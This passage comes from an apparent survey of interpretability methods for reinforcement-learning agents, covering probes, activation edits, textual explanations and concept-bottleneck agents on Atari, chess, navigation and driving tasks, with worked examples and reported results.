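The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups of frames. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) named this direction the concept activation vector. To find out whether an output depends on it, researchers multiply the vector $v$ by the gradient of the output. For an agent, the output could be the score $f_a$ of an action:

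$$S = \nabla_h f_a(h)\cdot v$$

If $S$ is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the action's score. The TCAV score is the share of examples for which $S$ is positive. Researchers compare it with the scores of random directions.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, A and B, and the concept is "the ball is above the paddle":

| Frame | Ball above paddle | A | B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
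| 1 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Yes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | No | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | No | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

A probe that checks whether A − B is above 1 classifies every frame correctly, and its vector is (1, −1). If the agent's score for "up" is A − B, the gradient is also (1, −1) and $S$ is 2. If the score is A + B, the gradient is (1, 1) and $S$ is zero. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the agent's score doesn't depend on the concept.

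The vector is less stable than this example suggests, because it changes with the random choice of negative examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies this variation, and the original software averages the scores from several sets of negative examples to reduce its effect. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that the TCAV score can also vary widely because it counts a barely positive $S$ as much as a large one.

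A vector can also mix several concepts, which *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls entanglement. Pong is an extreme case because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that a vector fitted to the ball's height in ordinary frames could just as well represent the paddle's height. To separate the two, the researcher would have to add frames from an altered game in which the heights differ.

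### Four concepts in small-board chess

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, probed two networks that had learned chess by playing against themselves, one on a 4 by 5 board and the other on a 6 by 6 board. The input uses the format of the chess program AlphaZero, which already identifies every piece and its square. The study therefore tests whether the networks compute relations between pieces, not whether they can recognise a piece in an image.

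The four concepts were having more pieces than the opponent, being able to capture the opponent's queen, having a checkmate available and being in check. A program can compute all of them from the rules. For each concept, the researchers gathered 250,000 positions where it held and 250,000 where it didn't, and kept a fifth of them for testing. They penalised the probe's weights, which favours probes that rely on few activations. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. With random labels, the probes scored about 0.

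On the small board, the probes detected an advantage in pieces early in training, a threat to the queen after about 30 rounds and an available checkmate after about 50. They detected check only weakly throughout, although the network learned to draw almost every game, the result of perfect play on that board. The network may play well without a concept that human players need, or it may represent check in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

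On the larger board, the probes detected an advantage in pieces and an available checkmate even before the network was trained. Hammersborg and Strümke think this happens because the network's skip connections carry the input past some layers. Comparing against random labels shows only that a probe isn't just memorising its examples. Testing whether the agent learned the concept requires a comparison with an untrained network.

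### Navigation from camera images

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, ran a similar study on agents that see simulated rooms through a camera. One agent has to find a certain kind of object. The other has to reach a point, and a sensor supplies the point's distance and direction. Both agents carry information between time steps in a layer of 512 units.

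The researchers made all the agents follow the same routes, which a person had steered to include collisions and detours. They trained sets of decision trees on the 512 activations to predict facts that the simulator had recorded. Such trees can find encodings that a linear probe would miss. As controls, the researchers used agents that had not trained on the tasks.

The better object-finding agent succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts. Predictions from this agent of whether the spot directly ahead was free had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth, while predictions from the other object-finding agents, trained or not, were much less accurate. In the point-finding task, however, the models could predict free spots even from untrained agents. Part of the information came from the sensor, because a change in the distance to the target shows that the agent has just moved, so the spot behind it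 must be free.

Dwivedi and colleagues then removed the units that mattered most for a prediction by fixing each at its average activation. In the object-finding agent, removing ten units that tracked whether the target was visible reduced the efficiency of its routes much more than removing 50 random units. In a point-finding agent, removing the 50 units most useful for predicting free spots changed almost nothing. The agent apparently didn't need them, though the remaining 462 units may have held the same information.

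In another test, removing the 50 units that best predicted the point-finding agent's distance from its starting place cut its success almost to zero. This initially suggested that the agent relied on knowing that distance. But six of these units were also among the best predictors of the distance to the target, and removing only those six drastically reduced the agent's success. If the researchers hadn't checked the overlap, they would have wrongly concluded that the agent relied on its distance from the start.

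### From decodable to used

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and used if the agent's output depends on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal link to the output. Researchers train the probe separately from the agent, so the probe can use anything a layer preserves from the image, even if later layers ignore it.

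To show that an agent uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations until the probe's output changes, then check whether the agent acts as if the concept had changed. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) applied this test to a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers edited the activations so that the probe detected a different piece on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

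Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, carried out the test on an agent trained by reinforcement learning. For a probe with weights $p$, they looked for the smallest change to the activations that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

In the two-channel example, editing frame 3, which has activations (2, 2), with $\alpha = 2$ gives (3, 1), the activations of frame 1. An agent that scores "up" by A − B would now be more inclined to move up, while one that uses A + B would behave the same.

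The table gives results for four concepts. F1 measures accuracy, accounting for both false alarms and missed cases. The other columns give the percentage of edits that changed the agent's action as intended. The last column counts an edit as successful if the agent followed any of the possible alternatives without getting a box stuck.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best alternative |
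|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction in which the player will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the player's direction but had even less effect on the agent, so a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the agent used the concept.

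A failed edit doesn't prove that the agent ignores the concept. In the 2025 study of path channels, which used a network of the same design, about half of the direct edits to the channels for the player's direction worked. The probe had probably found a direction in activation space that predicts the player's moves but isn't the one later layers use. The 2024 edits also changed only one square at a time, so the activations for neighbouring squares were still inconsistent with them.

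The way researchers train a probe affects which direction it finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests a probe's direction by replacing the part of the activations that lies along it with the same part from another input. In a language model that estimates when a person was born, for example, this swap should move the predicted decade towards the other person's. Probes trained without a penalty on their weights tended to find directions that fail such tests. The chess and Sokoban probes did include a penalty, which may help but doesn't replace the test.

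Researchers also need to show that an edit makes the agent do the particular thing the concept implies, because a large enough disturbance will change what almost any agent does. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. The six overlapping units in the navigation study show what can go wrong without such checks.

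### Explanations retrieved for a move

Most people would rather read a sentence than a probe's score. State2Explanation produces sentences for the board game Connect 4 and for Lunar Lander, in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. It receives the board as an array and the spacecraft's position and speed as numbers, so it doesn't have to interpret images.

Das and colleagues wrote rules that attach concepts to moves, such as "blocks an opponent win" or "decreases tilt", and a fixed sentence for every combination of concepts. They then trained two networks, one that turns the situations before and after a move into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a sentence. The lists form a shared embedding, in which a move should lie close to the sentence that explains it. For a move $s$ and a sentence $e$, training minimises

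$$\big(\lVert s-e\rVert - y\big)^2$$

where $y$ is 0 if they belong together and 1 if they don't. At a distance of 0.3, a correct pair has an error of 0.09 and a wrong pair an error of 0.49, so training pulls correct pairs together and pushes wrong ones apart. To explain a new move, the system retrieves the nearest sentence. It retrieved the wrong one 13.9 per cent of the time in Connect 4 and almost never in Lunar Lander.

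In a study with 75 participants, those who saw the explanations improved at Connect 4 more than those who saw no explanation, the estimated values of the moves, or only the agent's move. In Lunar Lander, with 105 participants, the full explanations didn't help, probably because almost every step involves several concepts. A version that dropped the less urgent concepts and merged repeated steps did help.

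These results show that the sentences are useful for learning the games, but they are not evidence about the agent's reasons, because the system never receives the agent's activations. Each sentence describes what a move achieves according to the researchers' rules. Two agents that make the same move in the same situation therefore get the same sentence, even if one calculated for a long time and the other chose by chance.

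Das and colleagues also used the retrieved explanations during training to decide when to give an agent an extra reward. The Connect 4 agent reached a similar win rate with about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent without these extra rewards. An agent rewarded for blocking its opponent's wins is more likely to have learned to look for them, but the researchers would need a probe and an edit to confirm this.

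### An agent that describes its route

Kondoh and Kanezaki (2025), in *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction*, trained the agent itself to describe its actions in words. Their agent moves through scanned buildings, using camera images and sound to find an object that makes a noise. The noise may stop before the agent arrives.

Nobody had written descriptions of the agent's routes, so the researchers trained a separate captioning network to turn a sequence of images and actions into a sentence. They trained it on 10,819 routes with instructions written by people. During reinforcement learning, the agent learns both to choose actions and to predict the captioning network's sentence, and the two tasks share some layers.

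Describing past actions improved the agent's navigation. It reached its goal in 37.4 per cent of attempts with sounds it had heard in training, up from 31.6, and in 31.4 per cent with new sounds, up from 24.7. Success with familiar sounds fell to 30.2 per cent when navigation and description shared all three layers of one part of the network instead of only two layers. Kondoh and Kanezaki expected sharing layers to make the descriptions more faithful, but navigation scores don't measure whether it did.

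A version that describes future actions has a more basic problem. During training, the captioner generated its sentences from the shortest path to the goal rather than the path the agent was going to take, so the agent learned to describe what a perfect navigator would do next.

The researchers also used descriptions to diagnose failures. In one case the agent stopped too far from a chair, and its description ended with "wait near the couch". They concluded that the agent had misjudged the distance, but the phrase may just be a common ending in the written instructions that the captioner learned from. Similarly, some descriptions mentioned stairs in hallways that had none, because hallways in the training data often had stairs.

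### Testing what a description claims

A description can accurately describe the picture, or how a sensible player would act, and still be wrong about the agent. For example, "The agent moved down to meet the ball" would fit most frames of ordinary Pong, even if the agent was following the opponent's paddle.

People can make the same error about themselves. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly altered. It concludes that a plausible rationale shows that a language model can generate rationales, but not that it can explain a decision.

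Checks that rely on readers or on predictions of ordinary behaviour have given mixed results. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used a language model to summarise captions of an agent's behaviour. Participants rated these summaries above video highlights, but were no better at recognising the agent from the summaries than from the videos. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant correlation between how often explanations contained invented statements and how well a language model predicted the agent's actions, so successful prediction does not guarantee that an explanation is true. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) converts the text into explicit rules so that a program can measure how well they fit the policy. This makes vague sentences testable, but the rules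 could still fit for the wrong reason.

Stronger tests come from driving models that write a reason and then plan a path, both based on camera images. These models learn largely from recorded driving, although some also receive reinforcement learning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four of them by changing the written reason while keeping the images the same. For example, they replaced "nudge left" because of a truck on the right with "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. A model might react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased the original reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

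$$\Delta = d_{\text{changed meaning}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d$ is how far the planned path moves. If the new meaning shifts the path by 0.5 metres and the paraphrase shifts it by 0.4, only 0.1 metres is due to meaning. They found that these effects were small compared with that of blanking the cameras. We would expect a smaller effect, since blanking the cameras is a drastic change, but a car that planned its path from the written reason should still respond strongly when "left" becomes "right".

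For three of the models, the researchers also erased the object named in the reason from the images, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 104 to 164 objects per model. If the car slowed down because of a pedestrian, both the stated reason and the path should change when the pedestrian is erased. From both kinds of test, Manalu and colleagues conclude that the models' stated reasons are only weakly connected to their driving.

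*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) separates the things in view from the things that affect the car. At a junction, a green light may be the reason to proceed, a waiting pedestrian would matter only after stepping into the road, and a parked van may not matter at all. A model that only describes the image could mention all three. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of questions about such differences correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered better did not plan better paths under hypothetical changes to the scene, but a comparison of so few models could have detected only a strong relationship.

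Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to train a driving model directly for faithfulness. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, they built a critic that scores whether the model's reasoning fits the images and whether each step follows from the one before, and used its scores as a reward. Their model scored 4 and 18 per cent higher on faithfulness than two models trained in other ways, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare, artificially created situations as a leading existing model. The stronger response is encouraging because it concerns what the car does. The faithfulness score is weaker evidence, since a model could give an accurate and orderly account of the road while steering for some other reason.

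## Agents that decide through named concepts

Most of the methods so far look for concepts inside a network that was free to compute its actions in any way. A concept bottleneck takes away some of that freedom. The agent first has to turn the image into a list of named values, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, and then has to choose its action from that list alone. It consists of two functions, $g$ from the observation to the concepts and $f$ from the concepts to the action:

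$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

In Pong, $g$ might output a ball height of 120 and a paddle height of 90, and $f$ might contain the rule "if the ball is more than 5 pixels above the paddle, move up". Since $f$ never receives the image, it can only use the values in $g$'s list. The list and the rule therefore explain the agent's actual computation, provided that each value matches its name and $f$ is simple enough to read.

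To make the values match their names, researchers usually train the agent on labelled concepts. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, give the standard objective:

$$L = L^{\text{RL}} + \lambda_C L^{C}$$

The first term is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, the second penalises wrong concept values, and $\lambda_C$ sets the balance between them. Training this way normally requires the correct concept values for every observation, which can mean millions of labels.

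### From a frame of Skiing to a decision

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut with Successive Concept Bottleneck agents (SCoBots), which split $g$ into two steps. An object extractor $\omega$ lists the objects on the screen, and a relation extractor $\mu$ computes relations between them. An action selector $\rho$ then chooses the action, so the whole policy is $\rho(\mu(\omega(s)))$.

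The table follows one decision in Skiing, where the player must steer downhill between pairs of flags. The positions are made up, but the last test is from a real agent's decision tree.

| Stage | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object extractor | Lists each object with its position, size, colour and so on | Player at x = 60, left flag at x = 80 |
| Relation extractor | Applies fixed functions such as distance and speed | Horizontal distance from player to left flag = 20 |
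| Action selector | Follows a decision tree | The distance is above 15, so steer right |

People wrote the relation extractor's functions in advance, so it needs no training. The researchers train the action selector with PPO as a neural network with two layers of 64 units, then distil it into a decision tree.

This trace shows how the agent used the flag, whereas an importance map would show only that the flag mattered. The trace doesn't show why the rule works, though. The Pong agent's tree was just as easy to read, but its comparison of the two paddles made sense only after the researchers studied how the opponent moves.

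### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and ordinary convolutional agents on nine Atari games, each for 20 million frames from three random starts. For the "guided" SCoBots, they also removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Convolutional agent | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
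| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

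Unguided SCoBots matched or beat the convolutional agents in almost every game, so restricting an agent to named concepts doesn't necessarily lower its score. Some of the wins are less impressive than they look. The same kind of convolutional agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix with an older version of the game software, far more than either SCoBot in the table. The large gain in Skiing came with an extra reward that the convolutional agent didn't get.

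Guidance also hurt performance in one game, Boxing, where the agent scored 69.0 with guidance and 97.1 without it. The concepts the researchers had removed included the boxers' previous positions and speeds, which a player would probably need to anticipate a punch.

### Repairs through the vocabulary

After finding the shortcut in the Pong tree, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent played ordinary Pong as well as before and also coped when the opponent was invisible. Nobody could make this repair as directly in a convolutional network, because it has no entry for the opponent.

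The repair removed the shortcut, but it also removed all information about the opponent, so the agent can't aim its shots away from the opponent as a person would. It now follows the ball like a person and wins by returning it at steep angles that the opponent struggles to reach.

Concepts can also serve as ingredients for extra rewards. If $g_k$ is the value of a concept, the added reward is a weighted sum:

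$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, g_k$$

In Pong, for example, a negative weight on the vertical distance between paddle and ball rewards the agent for staying level with the ball. With this reward, a beginner won a point about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents with this reward didn't rely on the opponent, so it may be possible to discourage the shortcut without deleting anything.

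In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys because that earns more points. The researchers added a reward for climbing and for moving in the right direction along each floor, and agents trained with it completed the level every time.

Their first attempt in Skiing shows how easily such rewards go wrong. They rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. It kept skiing only after they added a reward for speed.

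These reward corrections are possible without a bottleneck. A program that knows where the objects are could give the same reward to a convolutional agent, and anyone watching the agent play Kangaroo can see that it never climbs. The Pong repair is better evidence for the bottleneck, because the shortcut didn't show in normal play and the fix was to edit the agent's inputs.

### Noisy objects and absent relations

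Delfosse and colleagues tested how much the agents depend on perfect object lists by hiding each object with a probability of 5 per cent and shifting its coordinates at random, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents trained with this noise did about as well as those trained without it in every game except Kangaroo. But this test used the neural version of the action selector. A decision tree could be more fragile, since an error of 3 pixels can push a distance across the threshold of 15 and reverse the decision.

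In another test, they removed the relations and left only the properties of single objects. The neural version did clearly worse in one game, Seaquest, while the decision trees did worse in six. A network can compute the difference between two heights itself, but a tree of this kind compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold. Relations help keep the tree small enough to read, because without "ball height minus paddle height" it needs a long series of tests, such as "is the ball above 100?" followed by "is the paddle below 95?".

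### Where the objects came from

The SCoBots never had to find the objects in the image, which is the main reservation about these results. Their object lists came from OCAtari, a program that reads positions from the emulator's memory. Delfosse and colleagues call it quasi-perfect and acknowledge that they assumed a working object extractor. Their convolutional agents, by contrast, had to learn from pixels. The comparison therefore shows that named concepts are sufficient for good play, but the researchers largely assumed the step from pixels to objects, which makes pixel-based agents hard to explain.

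Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced OCAtari with an extractor that learns from unlabeled images. It learns to rebuild each frame from a background and separate objects, and additional training uses motion and treats an object in successive frames as the same object. A second program sorts the objects into classes by appearance, and a third tracks them from frame to frame. The researchers supplied some knowledge by hand by limiting detection to the areas where moving objects can appear.

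They used if-then rules instead of a decision tree. The table gives the best average score among four configurations in each case:

| Action selector and source of objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, objects from memory | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Rules, objects from memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Neural network, objects from pixels | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, objects from pixels | 14.4 | 51.8 |
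| Convolutional agent | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, the readable agent came close to the convolutional one in only one of four configurations, and scored between −7.6 and −3.2 in the other three. In Boxing, even the best readable agent scored more than 40 per cent lower than it did with objects read from memory. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one stage to the next.

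The extractor's errors were also more harmful than random noise. In Skiing, it classified many trees as the player. The trace of an agent with this extractor could include "the distance from the player to the left flag is above 15" when the agent had measured the distance from a tree. Every step would look sensible, and only a check against the real positions would reveal the mistake.

#### Coordinates that improve with the reward

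A later system, INSIGHT, got much better results by continuing to train its object extractor while the agent learned to play (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*). The researchers recorded about 10,000 frames per game and used existing segmentation and tracking models to mark the objects. A convolutional network learned from these examples to predict the objects' coordinates. The policy is a short set of equations that turn the coordinates into a score for each action.

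Equations this simple explore poorly, so during training an ordinary neural network plays the game and the equations learn to imitate it. After 10 million steps, INSIGHT scored higher than a comparable neural agent in seven of nine Atari games and slightly lower in the other two. In Pong, INSIGHT scored 20.9 and the neural agent scored 20.4.

The coordinates were not always accurate. The average error was 1.4 per cent of the screen's size in Pong but 16.3 per cent in Freeway. In all five games for which the researchers give details, training on the reward reduced the error for the objects that the policy uses, in Enduro from 12.2 to 6.7 per cent. But INSIGHT played Freeway almost perfectly despite the large error, so a high score does not guarantee that a number labelled as a position is close to the true position.

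INSIGHT also gives GPT-4 the equations, the current coordinates and the sensitivity of the action to each coordinate, and GPT-4 writes an explanation. This is a sounder basis than a caption of the screen, because GPT-4 receives the policy itself. Its explanation of one Pong move was right that the decision was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, so this agent seems to use the shortcut too, but wrong about how the agent's own paddle was moving. In a summary of the whole policy, Luo and colleagues also found the less convincing claim that "up" becomes less likely as the paddle rises, although one term in the equations could have the opposite effect. They did not measure how often such mistakes occur.

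### Labels from people and from language models

Someone still has to choose the agent's concepts. For SCoBots, the researchers wrote them by hand. If a game's memory isn't available, they also need labelled images, and labelling every frame is impractical.

Ye and colleagues designed LICORICE to need few labels. It alternates between learning concepts and learning to act, because a better player reaches scenes that a beginner never sees. From each round of play it picks frames at random intervals, so that they aren't nearly identical, and then asks for labels only where they are likely to be useful. To find those frames, it trains several concept models and measures how much they disagree:

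$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,g_i(s)=c\,\big]$$

If three of five models predict that a door is open and two predict that it is closed, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five make the same prediction, the disagreement is 0, and a label would probably add little.

The agents earned nearly the maximum reward with 300 to 500 labels in three simple environments, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. An earlier method with no limit on labels used between 1 and 15 million. However, the labels in these experiments simulated human answers using the environments' source code or memory, so they had none of the mistakes people would make.

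Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the labeller. The agents reached 83 and 88 per cent of the maximum reward in two grid worlds, where a typical concept is whether a door is open. They stayed below 25 per cent in Pong, Boxing and a pole-balancing task. In Pong, 87 per cent of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, partly because it had to pick exact positions from hundreds of possibilities and partly because a single frame doesn't show speed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. *CDE* (2025) treats a model's labels more cautiously, as noisy hints. Its concepts are segmentation masks, which outline regions of the image and don't require a new vocabulary for every game.

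Pretrained detectors can already find the objects in natural photographs. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) uses them to build image classifiers without new object or concept labels, and notes that earlier object-based bottlenecks had worked only on synthetic images. The paper doesn't test agents.

#### Concepts attached to parts of the screen

*Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from frames in which people have marked the important objects. It illustrates the idea with CoinRun, where the concepts are the hero and two kinds of enemy, but its experiments use six Atari games.

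The agent divides the image into patches, suppresses the irrelevant ones and uses attention to match the rest to concepts. A separate network, trained on the annotated frames, supplies target maps for all later frames, so people don't have to annotate each one. The agent scored higher than an ordinary PPO agent in five games and slightly lower in Pong (20.2 against 20.6). In three games, an average of about 82 per cent of participants judged that it had named an important object correctly. This is evidence that the coloured regions match what people see, but it doesn't show what the agent does with them.

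#### Learning what "left of" means

Even a familiar relation can need a new definition in every game. In Seaquest, being left of a diver depends only on horizontal position. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same floor. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, have the agent learn such definitions by playing. A small neural network computes how true a relation is from the offset between two objects, scaled by the screen's width $W$ and height $H$:

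$$0\le v(d_x,d_y)\le 1,\qquad d_x=(x_1-x_2)/W,\quad d_y=(y_1-y_2)/H$$

An agent trained only on reward could swap "left" and "right" without losing score. To prevent this, a language model first writes a general definition of each relation as a short program. Training then penalises differences between the learned and written definitions on a grid of 49 by 49 offsets, and this penalty can fade as training continues.

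In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, agents scored 910 with definitions written by the language model Claude and 1,280 with definitions learned from reward alone. Combining the two raised the score to 3,625, close to the 3,683 reached with expert-written definitions. The learned version of "left of the ladder" correctly applied mainly along the ladder's own floor.

The learned definitions were not always right. In some runs, "left of the ladder" also applied to a ladder on a different floor, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top floor, probably because reaching that floor earned so much reward. A rule with these relations still reads as plain English, so people would misunderstand it unless they also inspected the definitions.

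With the enemies restored, the agents that earned the most reward weren't the best at achieving the game's intended goal. In Kangaroo, the agent with learned relations scored highest, at 8,155, but reached the joey 0.79 times per game, against 3.48 for the agent with expert definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with expert definitions scored highest but never rescued all six divers, while the agent with relations based on GPT-4o's definitions did so about once per game.

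GRAIL automates only part of the work. Shindo and colleagues still supply the list of relations, take the objects from OCAtari, and have a language model write the rules.

### Values that carry more than their names

The most serious objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, which occurs when a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose the concept is "the ball is above the paddle" and $g$ outputs a probability. When the ball is just above the paddle, the best action is to stay, and when it is far above, the best action is to move up. The concept is true in both cases, so a true-or-false value would not let $f$ choose between these actions. But if $g$ outputs 0.6 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, $f$ can distinguish them, because the value now also encodes how far the ball is above the paddle.

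*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the predicted values $\hat c$ give about the target $y$ beyond what the true labels $c$ give:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

$H$ is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. For an agent, $y$ can be the best action. If the two Pong cases are equally common, the label leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the action and the predicted value leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

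Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that in image classification, a network's concept outputs can carry information beyond the concepts they name. They trained a network on handwritten digits to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed all fours and fives from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image and should have been useless. Yet a second network used their predicted values to tell odd digits from even ones with 69 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it resembles a 4, and that resemblance gives some information about which digit it is.

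In this experiment the concepts were trained first, without using the odd-or-even task. Freezing the concept network while the agent learns to act, as LICORICE does, therefore makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out. INSIGHT is more prone to leakage because it adjusts its coordinates while learning from the reward. SCoBots avoid the problem at this stage only because their objects come from the game's memory.

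The agent built by Ji and colleagues probably leaks too. By their formula, the score of each action is a weighted sum of one number per concept. Each number is the concept's average weight over the whole image, and averaging discards position. If the number for "ball" measured only how much ball is visible, it would be about the same wherever the ball was, and the agent would have no basis for choosing where to move. But the agent scores 20.2 in Pong, so it must get the position from somewhere. Unless the program contains something that the formula omits, the numbers for "ball" and the other concepts must also encode where things are. Ji and colleagues prove that these numbers faithfully represent each concept's contribution to the action, but the proof assumes that the concepts' names are accurate.

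#### Tests and partial remedies

One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it on. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised limit on information, and warns that designs that instead give each concept a list of numbers tend to leak more. Rounding would work in the Pong example with 0.6 and 0.9, but it helps less with coordinates, which need many possible values. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about an image.

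*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leakage in image classifiers. The first retrains the model with the concept labels shuffled so they no longer match the images. If the model still classifies well, it must be passing information around the labels. The second replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on information that the true concepts don't contain. One model passed both tests, while another leaked strongly.

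The second test would be easy to run on Atari agents, because OCAtari supplies the true positions. Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on a LICORICE agent. They corrupted its concepts at random, and the reward recovered as they replaced them with true values one at a time. An agent that depended heavily on hidden information would probably have gained less from true values. In a grid world, changing only whether the door was open changed the agent's action, which is direct evidence that the agent uses this concept.

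*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task, and the two need not be equally harmful. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that leakage can be a useful warning, because a model that does much better with probabilities than with yes-or-no labels may have a vocabulary that doesn't suit the task. This warning helps researchers improve an agent, but it doesn't help a person who has to rely on the current agent's explanations.

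### What the vocabulary leaves out

An agent's explanations can only use the concepts in its vocabulary. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where the object list contains the ghosts and the player but not the maze, which isn't an object with a position. A ghost 10 pixels away is dangerous in the player's corridor but harmless behind a long wall, yet the "distance" relation has the same value in both cases. They suggest adding concepts from path-finding programs, such as the number of steps to a ghost through the maze.

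A good score doesn't show that an agent's vocabulary of concepts is complete. INSIGHT scored 3,043 in Ms. Pac-Man using only object coordinates, while the comparable neural agent scored 2,737. Since the walls of a given maze never move, an agent could learn from experience which moves work at which coordinates. The numbers in its equations would then encode what it knows about the maze, but no named concept would represent that knowledge.

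Missing concepts also make leakage more likely. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task where the answer is yes if at least two of three independent facts are true, and gave the model concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck model scored 0.999 because training had encoded the third fact in its values for the other two. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing fact did not reliably help, since the unit often failed to capture it.

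### Paths around the concepts

The simplest way to compensate for missing concepts is to pass some unnamed information to the action selector. Zabounidis and colleagues added an optional channel for this, called a residual, to a bottleneck for teams of agents. Delfosse and colleagues left it out of SCoBots to keep them understandable. Such a channel can restore the agent's score, but the agent may then base any decision on it while the named concepts still look reasonable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* likewise treats these bypasses as a direct route for information about the task.

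The full version of GRAIL has an open bypass. It mixes a policy based on named relations with an ordinary neural policy that receives the pixels:

$$\pi = \beta\,\pi^{\text{neural}} + (1-\beta)\,\pi^{\text{logic}}$$

The weight $\beta$ changes from moment to moment. In Kangaroo, for example, readable rules shift control to the neural policy when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close. A person can therefore see when the unexplained part controls the agent, which a hidden residual does not show. But this happens when a mistake loses a life, and when people would most want an explanation.

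The concepts in a bottleneck don't have to be named. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) train teams of agents whose decisions pass through a small set of learned, unlabelled "concepts". This avoids the limits of a fixed vocabulary, but someone has to work out afterwards what each concept means, as with the channels of an ordinary network.

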